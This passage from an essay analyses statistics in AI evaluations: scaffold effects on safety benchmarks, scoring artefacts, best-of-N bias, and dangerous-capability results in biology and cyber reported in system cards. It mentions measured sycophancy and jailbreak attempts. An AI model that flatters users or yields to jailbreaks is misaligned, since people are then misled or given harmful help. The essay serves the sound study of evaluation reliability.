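He registered his hypotheses before collecting the data and applied Holm's correction to the three main comparisons, each between one scaffold and the direct set-up. The main departures from the plan that he lists were adding a sixth model, replacing the registered statistical model, and adding the sycophancy benchmark after he realised that his original questions tested factual knowledge rather than sycophancy.

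In the direct set-up, 75.9% of responses were safe by the benchmarks' standards. Map-reduce lowered this share by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both 0.8-point drops were statistically significant after correction (p = 0.017), but small enough to pass an equivalence test with a registered margin of ±2 points.

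Gringras built much of the experiment's software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so he repeated the analysis without that model. The effect of map-reduce shrank to 5.6 points but remained highly significant. The other two effects were no longer significant.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

The averages conceal large differences between benchmarks. These are the changes from the direct set-up, in percentage points:

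| Benchmark | What it tests | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Belief in common misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's opinion | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Only four of these 12 effects pass the equivalence test on their own: ReAct's on every benchmark except the refusal one, and the multi-agent scaffold's on the refusal one. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless on average largely because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets part of its loss on BBQ.

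The effect of map-reduce varies just as much between models. It lowered the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini each gained about one point. On the sycophancy questions, where the average hardly moved, Opus fell 16.8 points to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose 18.8 points to 29.8%.

The 35.6-point gap between the changes for Opus and Llama 4 is partly a product of selection, because these were the most extreme of five models. But with about 500 questions per model, chance alone would spread the five changes over only about seven points, so the difference is real. Its interpretation is less clear. A scaffold that merely made answers more random would raise a score as low as Llama 4's 11%, so that model may not have become better at resisting pressure. Randomness does not explain the fall for Opus as easily.

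Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The benchmark figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty, and the scaffold figure is small because opposite effects cancel. The choice of scaffold can still have a large effect on a particular model's score on a particular benchmark. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's highest and lowest scores across the four set-ups were 47.5 points apart.

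### What reached the model

Map-reduce changed the questions, because the model usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras recorded the inputs to 423 of the calls that answered sub-questions and found options in only eight. The final call still received the full question.

He then reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with the options added to every call. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the accuracy lost with map-reduce for four of the five models, and none of it for Llama 4. Opus, for example, got 189 of the 200 right in the direct set-up, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Adding the options also changed the prompt, so the experiment does not show exactly how much of the loss came from missing options.

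Another experiment changed only the wording of the instructions. Each of six models answered 300 BBQ questions through the same chain of four calls, with instructions that ranged from neutral to an aggressive review for bias. The neutral wording moved scores by less than four points. The aggressive wording lowered every model's score, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Models told to look hard for bias were more likely to answer that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer. On TruthfulQA, an aggressive search for misconceptions raised every model's score, by between 0.4 points (Opus) and 18.7 points (Llama 4).

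Gringras reports these results without significance tests. With 300 questions, a change of 22 points is far more than chance would explain, but the 2.3-point change for Opus amounts to seven questions and could easily be chance.

A further experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions, using five models and 220 questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
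|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on questions testing facts about AI. These differences combine the effect of the format with that of the scorer, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while a judge model graded the open-ended ones. Some also rest on very few questions. Only ten tested facts about AI, and the confidence interval for their difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

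Comparing two models in the same format did not cancel such effects on the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 15 points in multiple-choice form but lost to it by 15 points in open-ended form.

### Scoring the same outputs differently

The effect of a scoring rule is easiest to isolate when two rules score the same outputs. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and mention several options before it chooses one. When Gringras counted the last answer in each response as the model's choice, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ in the baseline ("passthrough") condition rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

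For the refusal benchmark, he compared a judge model with an older method that looks for keywords typical of refusals. Cohen's kappa between the two was only 0.35 across 11,622 responses. He examined five exploratory findings under both rules and concluded that the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. DeepSeek's refusal rate on borderline requests appeared to fall by 14.2 points under the keyword scorer but rose by 3.6 points under the judge. The keyword scorer flagged 39.3% of intermediate calls for leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. Only one finding, that map-reduce reduces refusals of harmless requests, was about the same size under both.

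The keyword scorer tended to mistake long, reasoned refusals for partial compliance. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this error would make a harmless model look dangerous, especially with scaffolds that produce longer answers. The judge is probably more reliable, since a second judge model agreed with it on 94.7% of a sample. But two judge models can share a bias, and Gringras acknowledges that blinded human grading would be a stronger check on his open-ended scores.

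Some scoring errors are bugs. In a side experiment on commercial agent software, the scoring program searched for a single capital letter and read the pronoun "I" as an answer. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points once the bug was fixed. The researcher found the bug by reading raw outputs. The specification curve had not revealed it, and a correction for multiple testing would not have either.

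His figures changed considerably between versions. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he reported a 16.2-point difference between scores on open-ended and multiple-choice BBQ questions, compared with 4.8 points in the later paper. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. He also wrote in the post that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", but in the paper he says that the data cannot separate the two.

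### Counting significant specifications

Gringras checked his main results with two specification curves, which vary how the responses are analysed rather than how the models are run. The primary curve combines three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two treatments of unreadable answers, for 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly lowered measured safety in all 18. The multi-agent scaffold differed significantly from the direct set-up in 15, and ReAct in 12.

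The 18 analyses behind the 100% figure for map-reduce overlap heavily, since even the smallest specification keeps about two thirds of the responses, so they don't amount to 18 independent confirmations. The counts also depend on how the standard errors are calculated. An earlier version of the curve ignored that the same question appears many times in the data, and correcting this changed 13 of the 54 results from non-significant to significant.

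The larger, exploratory curve varies nine analytic choices across five models, for 384 specifications. Map-reduce appears in 256 of them and significantly lowers measured safety in 233, or 91%. The multi-agent scaffold significantly raised measured safety in 74.2% of specifications, although the main analysis found a small but significant fall. This scaffold helps on some benchmarks and with some models and hurts with others, so its average effect can change sign depending on which benchmarks and models are included. The number of significant results therefore doesn't show which sign is right, because the specifications may estimate different averages.

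Gringras does not report the joint test that normally completes a specification curve analysis. He had registered 500 permutations for the curve but gives only counts, medians and separate confidence intervals. He acknowledges that the counts are not a test of the curve and that he made no correction across specifications.

A joint test would hardly have changed the conclusion about map-reduce, because its p-value was below 10⁻²⁵ even without Opus and would remain tiny after multiplication by 384. The other two scaffolds had uncorrected p-values of 0.009 and 0.010 in the main analysis, which are above the 0.0028 threshold of a Bonferroni correction for 18 specifications. The maxT correction would be less strict because the specifications overlap heavily, and these effects might or might not have survived it.

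PIMA would have supplied that correction and identified the specifications that show an effect. It would have been even more useful for comparing the configurations. Six models, three scaffolds and four benchmarks give 69 comparisons with the direct set-up, after removing the three without usable Gemini data. Gringras marks the significant ones by controlling the false discovery rate, a weaker standard than controlling the family-wise error rate. He could have used PIMA instead by flipping the signs of each question's differences together across every model and scaffold.

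A rough calculation suggests that, on the sycophancy questions under map-reduce, he could have named only Opus and Llama 4 as models whose scores changed, even with a Bonferroni correction for 69 comparisons. That correction requires a difference of about 3.4 standard errors. Opus fell by about 5.5 standard errors and Llama 4 rose by about 7.6, while the other three models changed by at most 1.4.

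All three scaffolds are compared with the same direct run of each model, which would rule out PIMA's small-sample guarantee. But each comparison has about 500 questions or more, so PIMA's large-sample result should be a good approximation.

### How small an effect one configuration can reveal

Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each configuration separately. The effect of a scaffold varies between models (χ² = 493 with 15 degrees of freedom) and between benchmarks (χ² = 938 with 9) far more than chance would explain, so knowing how map-reduce affects Opus gives little idea of how it affects Llama 4.

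Testing each configuration is harder than recommending it. By his own calculation, 500 questions per set-up give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points from a baseline of 90%. This assumes a single test at the 5% level and two independent groups of responses. Comparing the same questions in both set-ups usually helps. The detectable difference then depends on how often a question's score changes, which was 14.8% of the time in his paired comparisons overall and about 27% of the time for sycophancy under map-reduce. The approximate differences that 500 questions can detect are:

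| Comparison | One test at 5% (points) | One of 69 tests, Bonferroni (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups, 90% baseline | 5.8 | 9 |
| Same questions, 14.8% of scores change | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Same questions, 27% of scores change | 6.5 | 9.8 |

An experiment of this size can therefore detect the large shifts but would often miss a drop of four or five points in a single configuration. Showing equivalence within the two-point margin requires even more data. If 14.8% of scores change and the true effect is zero, an evaluator needs about 3,200 questions in one configuration for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Gringras had enough data to show it for two scaffolds because he pooled models and benchmarks, but he warns against such pooling in his conclusion.

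His recommendation is a sound warning against applying one configuration's result to another, but testing each configuration separately may not give a clear answer. With 100 tasks, and scores that change as often as his did overall, an evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, even before correcting for having tested several configurations.

### From safety benchmarks to capability tasks

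Gringras did not run his scaffolds on tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because such experiments could reveal new ways to attack. His effect sizes are therefore weak evidence of how much a scaffold would change a model's score on a task such as breaking into a network. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities also cares more about the best configuration than about the average one.

The mechanisms are more likely to carry over. Whatever the question is about, a scaffold can drop information the model needs, and a scoring program can misread an answer. Either fault can affect one model more than another, so comparing a new model with an earlier one in the same configuration does not necessarily cancel out the error.

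Two of his control experiments come closer to measuring capability. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, all five models scored 7 to 11 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended versions. Part of this gap was an artefact, because some open-ended versions still referred to options that the model could not see. In the direct set-up, removing three such questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge could also overstate what a model can recall without seeing answer options.

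In the other control, the models answered 500 questions about AI. Map-reduce changed the score on 30.9% of them, but the gains and losses almost cancelled, leaving a net change of −0.8 points. A test of the average difference would detect no effect, even though the scaffold had changed which questions the models got right.

Small differences in scoring can also change results on ordinary capability tasks. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras recounts a joint exercise in late 2024 in which the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, with the same style of prompt. They got different results, which they traced to how each institute's software read the answers and how long it allowed them to be.

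*Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability benchmark with 18 sets of questions in Russian about images, sound and video, and ten prompts for each set. Some prompts shift scores by a statistically significant amount. To keep any one prompt from deciding the result, the researchers spread the ten prompts evenly over the questions and report an average. For most sets they also average two scoring rules, an exact match with the correct answer and the verdict of a judge model.

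This is a sensible way to rank models, but it suits a dangerous-capability evaluation badly because an average over ten prompts can hide the one that elicits the capability. Each question also gets only one prompt, so a set of 600 questions provides 60 per prompt. With scores near 50%, the difference between two prompts then has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Running every prompt on every question would take ten times as many runs but would allow paired tests.

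### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) varied the scaffold on tasks that resemble the agentic part of a capability evaluation. GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He registered his plan, then ran five models with three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the answer. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

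The widest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the provider's interface, which affected only the scaffolds other than ReAct. Counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. The true gap may lie in between, because the crashes followed failed attempts to fetch web pages and may have been more common on difficult questions.

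ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so Starace cannot attribute the gap to how the scaffolds organise the work. An evaluator who wants to know which complete scaffold elicits more capability can ignore these differences.

He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the crashed runs excluded, this held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the smallest model, 13 for the next and 3 for the most capable. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the most capable model had the largest gap.

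The gap between the best and worst scaffold can mislead because it can never be negative. For GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, the gap was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 13.2, and Starace treats the fact that the interval excludes zero as borderline evidence of an effect. But judging from the uncertainty in his pairwise comparisons, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about four points by chance. None of the three pairwise differences for this model is significant.

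The pairwise differences are a better basis for naming scaffolds. Five models, two levels and three pairs give 30 comparisons. With crashed runs counted as wrong, nine have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but Starace does not correct these intervals for their number. Using the standard errors that the intervals imply, Holm's correction leaves five:

| Model | Level | Better scaffold | Worse scaffold | Difference (points) |
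|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | ReAct | Plan, then execute | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | Planner, actor and rater | ReAct | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | Plan, then execute | ReAct | 17 |

The scaffold that plans first and then executes is the worst one for Claude Haiku 4.5 but beats ReAct for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing one of these models and then used it on both would have underestimated the other model's capabilities.

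## What published dangerous-capability evaluations report

AI developers publish most of their dangerous-capability results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Published records usually give an average score and sometimes an interval around it. That is enough for some claims, but to judge a claim about one configuration, a reader also needs to know how many configurations the evaluators tried, how they chose the one they reported, and how the model did on each task.

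### Biology tests in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran three automated evaluations to assess whether the model could help people with basic technical training produce known biological weapons, and set a level of notable performance for each. One was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory virology questions that include images.

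| Evaluation | Size | Notable if | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | Task 1 | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology | Task 2 | Score above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| VCT | 322 questions | At least the expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria each | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 pathogens |

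Anthropic concludes that the model may have crossed the threshold, and applies the matching safeguards. It reports no correction for multiple testing, and the VCT result doesn't need one. With 322 questions, the standard error of a score is less than three percentage points, so 0.58 is about 13 standard errors above the experts' average. An evaluator could have tried thousands of configurations without reaching that score by luck.

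On the first long-form task, the score of 0.81 is so little above the 0.80 threshold that the choice of set-up could decide the outcome. The card gives two accounts of which version of the model produced such scores. In the summary of findings, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, the finished model. In the description of methods, it explains that refusals lowered scores on these biology tasks, so several results come from an earlier snapshot without the usual safety training. The second account is more specific and probably the accurate one.

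Using the model version that refuses least is a sensible way to measure capability. But if an evaluator runs two equally capable versions and reports the higher score, that score is too high by a little over half a standard error on average. An evaluator making a claim about one configuration therefore has to name the version and the rule for choosing it.

The VCT results also show that a change of software can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic had updated its implementation of the test so that newer models could reason before answering. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old implementation and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Opus 5 therefore went from three points ahead to four points behind. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable because all four scores are far above the threshold of 0.221. By the same reasoning,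 Mythos 5.1's three-point lead over Opus 5 on the new implementation means little.

In the DNA-screening test, the model met all five criteria only once, for one pathogen. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may pass some designs that would not work. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of attempts and the model makes ten attempts at each of the ten pathogens, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A single pass under such a grader would be weak evidence of capability. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards.

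The card also describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists with AI largely overcame the gap in expertise. They may be right, but there are only ten ways to choose two teams from five, so a shuffling test could not have produced a p-value below 0.1 however well the specialists had done.

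### An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares four variants that share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Each variant took the VCT at least ten times, and the four scored between about 59% and 62%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. As with Anthropic's result, the gap for every variant is so wide that it would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

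The comparison with the previous model is much less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on the VCT than GPT-6 Astra, but the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra differed from each other by at least as much. It also did better on an updated version of the VCT and on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Two equally capable models would produce a similar mix of gains and losses. SecureBio therefore reports mixed changes rather than an overall improvement. An evaluator who published only the best of the five comparisons could have announced an improvement.

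These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer. This is right for estimating what the model knows, but two models may refuse different questions. A paired test then has to either use only the questions both models answered or count refusals as failures, and the evaluator should choose between these before seeing the results.

The timetable shows why evaluators rarely have a fixed list of configurations. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and received updated configurations on November 6, a week before the final report was due. The update followed SecureBio's finding that an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test. The updated variant refused all of them. In a joint sign-flipping test, the second batch would have had to count as a new family, with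 its own share of the permitted error.

### Cyber results and a test that became too easy

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports results on four cyber evaluations. Its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation it reports. This claim is about all the tests together, so it needs no correction for their number, but it does depend on the company having chosen the tests before seeing the scores. The evidence is also weaker than it sounds if the scores are close. If two models were equally capable, the newer one would score higher on all of four independent tests one time in 16 by chance.

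OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The test cannot distinguish between configurations that all get perfect scores. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen material from the test in training. Such a leak would affect every configuration, so OpenAI needed new tasks and built a set of 20 vulnerabilities.

A set of 20 tasks gives an imprecise estimate of a model's success rate. If a model solved 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 27% to 73%. If it solved all 20, the interval would still extend down to 83%. To identify a significant difference between a new model and an earlier one in a specific configuration out of 24, using Holm's correction, the two models must get different results on at least nine of the 20 tasks.

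For some claims, 20 tasks are more than enough. If a model produces an attack on a previously unknown flaw and the evaluators confirm that it works, they have shown that the model has the capability. A model without it would not have succeeded by luck, however many configurations they had tried. Multiple testing becomes a problem when the scoring rule can pass a failed attempt, when a guess can be right, or when the claim is about a rate or an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports as its main cyber finding that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a claim that at least one configuration works. The results on the fresh vulnerabilities likewise came from a model with special access, so they do not show what an ordinary user of the default product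 could do.

### AI research and the choice of deciding tests

The decisions about AI research rest less on any single score. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the company's threshold because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic adds that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, was consistent with this. None of the tests for naming a configuration apply to a company's pace of progress, because it provides no set of tasks whose signs an evaluator could flip.

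OpenAI, by contrast, determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, but that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these determinations from the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. As with named configurations, two models on either side of a threshold may differ very little.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used for the threshold decision from "additional informational assessments" in biology, cyber and AI self-improvement, as medical trials separate primary from exploratory outcomes. Other developers could copy this separation, which keeps the family of tests small so that each deciding test retains more power. It works only if the developer assigns tests to the two groups before seeing the results. Otherwise the developer could move a worrying result to the informational group and put a reassuring one in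 its place.

Some of the newer tests could not support a decision. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Results from the same academic are probably similar, so a sign-flip test should flip their signs together, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.008, too large to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 24 configurations. Turner also quotes the description of a simulated laboratory test for which OpenAI says it has not yet set any level of concern, so whoever sets the level will already know one model's result.

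### One explicit statement about multiple comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) directly addresses multiple comparisons, which is rare, though for safety violations instead of capabilities. The company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model and its predecessor each write the final reply, and compared how often the replies broke its content policies. It used Fisher's exact test at the 10% level, "without correcting for multiple comparisons". Two categories changed significantly. Sexual content violations rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and mental health violations fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

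If OpenAI tested ten categories and nothing had changed in any of them, independent tests at exactly this level would flag at least one category 65% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The two results are therefore weak evidence about those particular categories. The lenient level is still defensible for screening, because missing a danger can be worse than rechecking a result. OpenAI also discloses its rule, so readers can adjust for the number of tests themselves.

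OpenAI also notes in the card that scores for earlier models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at their launch. Anyone who compares a new model's score with one from an old card may therefore be comparing it with a version that has since changed. A valid comparison needs both models' results from the same evaluation.

### The case for reporting the best result

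Evaluators have a good reason to publish the highest score they can find. Someone who wants to misuse a model will try many prompts, add tools and keep whatever works, so an average over ordinary set-ups would understate the threat. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that it tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

A weak set-up can make models look much less capable than they are. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark published by Meta, includes tests of whether language models can exploit memory errors in small programs. The best published score on its buffer-overflow tests was 5%, and a reader might have concluded that such models posed no threat of this kind. In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown software flaws, gave models room to reason at length, a debugger, a way to run code and several independent attempts. The score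 rose to 100%, and on a harder set of memory-corruption tests it rose from 24% to 76%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally weak configurations could not have produced an increase that large.

Counting several attempts can raise a score a great deal without any change of tools. If a model solves every task with probability 0.15 on each independent attempt, it solves a given task at least once in eight attempts with probability

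1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73.

If it instead always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the others, the score is still 15% after eight attempts. The average from single attempts is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated results for each task.

The higher figure is the relevant one if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer can tell at once, so one success in eight is a real threat, but someone following a biological protocol may not be able to pick out the one sound answer in eight. Anthropic's red-teamers, experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help, found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. For biology, a single-attempt score or a majority vote may be closer to the help a novice would get.

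When repeated attempts matter, the evaluator can report success as a function of the number of attempts. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attack and the attacks are independent, it has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. This measures a worst case, but the rule is fixed and means the same thing for every model, unlike the best score from a search of unknown length.

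### Why the best score is too high

The maximum of several noisy scores overestimates the best configuration, because

E[max(X₁, …, X_K)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[X_K]),

where X_k is the observed score of configuration k and E denotes its average over many repetitions. The reason is simple. The highest observed score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best configuration, and it is sometimes higher because another configuration got lucky.

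The bias depends on how close the configurations' true pass rates are. With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50% everywhere, the better of two independent scores is about 3 points too high on average, and the best of ten is about 8 points too high. If two configurations have true pass rates of 70% and 50%, the bias almost disappears, because the weaker one rarely scores higher. Reporting the maximum is therefore less misleading when elicitation has made a large difference, as in the Project Zero case, than when it has made none.

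The evaluator can correct this bias by rerunning the winning configuration and reporting the new score, which had no part in the selection. In the example with 24 configurations, this takes only one more set of outputs from the new model on top of the original 12. She should not report the higher of the two scores, which would be another maximum, or their average, which would keep half of the bias. If she is claiming an improvement over the earlier model, she has to rerun that model as well. Fresh runs remove the bias from lucky answers, but removing the effect of tailoring a prompt to the tasks requires held-out tasks.

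This also answers the evaluators' argument, because an attacker benefits from the true success rate of the best method he finds, not from luck in someone else's test. The rerun score estimates that rate only for the best configuration in the search, and a better one may exist. Similarly, tests at maximum reasoning effort give an upper bound only if no lower setting, other prompt or better scaffold would perform better.

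Readers can better judge a maximum score when they also see the results at neighbouring settings. OpenAI reports GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort. If the score climbs steadily to a peak at the highest level, that peak is probably genuine, whereas a lone spike at a middle level would suggest luck. Developers can also misreport which setting performed best. In June 2026, Anthropic issued a correction about which effort level had performed best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

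### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard comes with a template for developers and a rubric for outside readers. It covers only the quality of the report, so a poor evaluation could still score well if its developer described it fully.

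The checklist has six parts: the threat the test addresses, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Several items are directly relevant to claims about one configuration. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, and representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. It should also state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance.

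These items would have prevented some of the confusion described above, including the two accounts of which snapshot Anthropic tested. McCaslin and colleagues give another example, in which OpenAI changed a published benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the benchmark harder and more realistic, but readers can follow such a change only if the developer documents it well.

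The checklist has no item for the number of configurations the evaluators tried and discarded, results on individual tasks, or a correction for multiple comparisons. A developer could try any number of configurations, report the maximum, its interval and a few alternative conditions, and still satisfy every item on performance. Adding an item for the number of configurations tried would fix most of this problem with almost no extra work.

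### Which records could support a claim about one configuration

Reported averages are enough to show that one model outperforms another when the gap is very large, but not when it is small. Mythos 5.1's lead of 0.03 over Opus 5 on the VCT amounts to about ten of the 322 questions. With one answer per question, McNemar's test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.02 if the models disagreed on 20 questions and 0.16 if they disagreed on 80, even though the published scores would be the same in both cases.

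| Record | What it supports | What a claim about one configuration would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 on the VCT | A score far above the expert average | Nothing for that threshold; results on each question to rank it against other models |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 on the first long-form task | A score close to the threshold | Repeated runs of a named snapshot, and the number of set-ups tried |
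| SecureBio: GPT-6.2 Astra on the VCT | Scores far above the expert baseline in all four variants | Results on each question, with refusals marked, to show an improvement over GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: Astra on 20 fresh vulnerabilities | A claim about the model with special access | Results on each vulnerability in every configuration, to show which tools or prompts matter |
| Anthropic: the decision on AI research | An expert judgement about the whole model | A fixed set of tasks and a reference condition |

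The most useful addition would be a table of results with one row per task and one column per configuration, for both the new model and its reference condition. Anyone could then run the joint sign-flipping test, apply the maxT correction, and check whether a few tasks produced the whole effect. If a developer will not release the table, a p-value for every configuration it tried would at least allow Holm's correction. Neither correction can be applied using results from only the successful configurations.

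Alongside the table, readers need to know which tasks belong to the same family, how many runs each entry is based on, which runs crashed or ended in a refusal, and whether the evaluators reused one run of the earlier model. They also need to know when the evaluators fixed the list of configurations and whether the evaluators changed a prompt or a scoring rule after reading the results.

The statistical tests need only the scores and family labels, so developers who reasonably worry that detailed results would help attackers can number the tasks without describing them. With one pass/fail result for each of 322 questions under each of 24 configurations, the data for each model would be 7,728 ones and zeros, or less than a kilobyte. The prompts and scaffolds are more sensitive, since a description of the highest-scoring one could serve as instructions. For such material, McCaslin and colleagues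 recommend that developers give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. That body could run the joint test and publish the adjusted p-values under neutral labels, while keeping the highest-scoring prompt secret.
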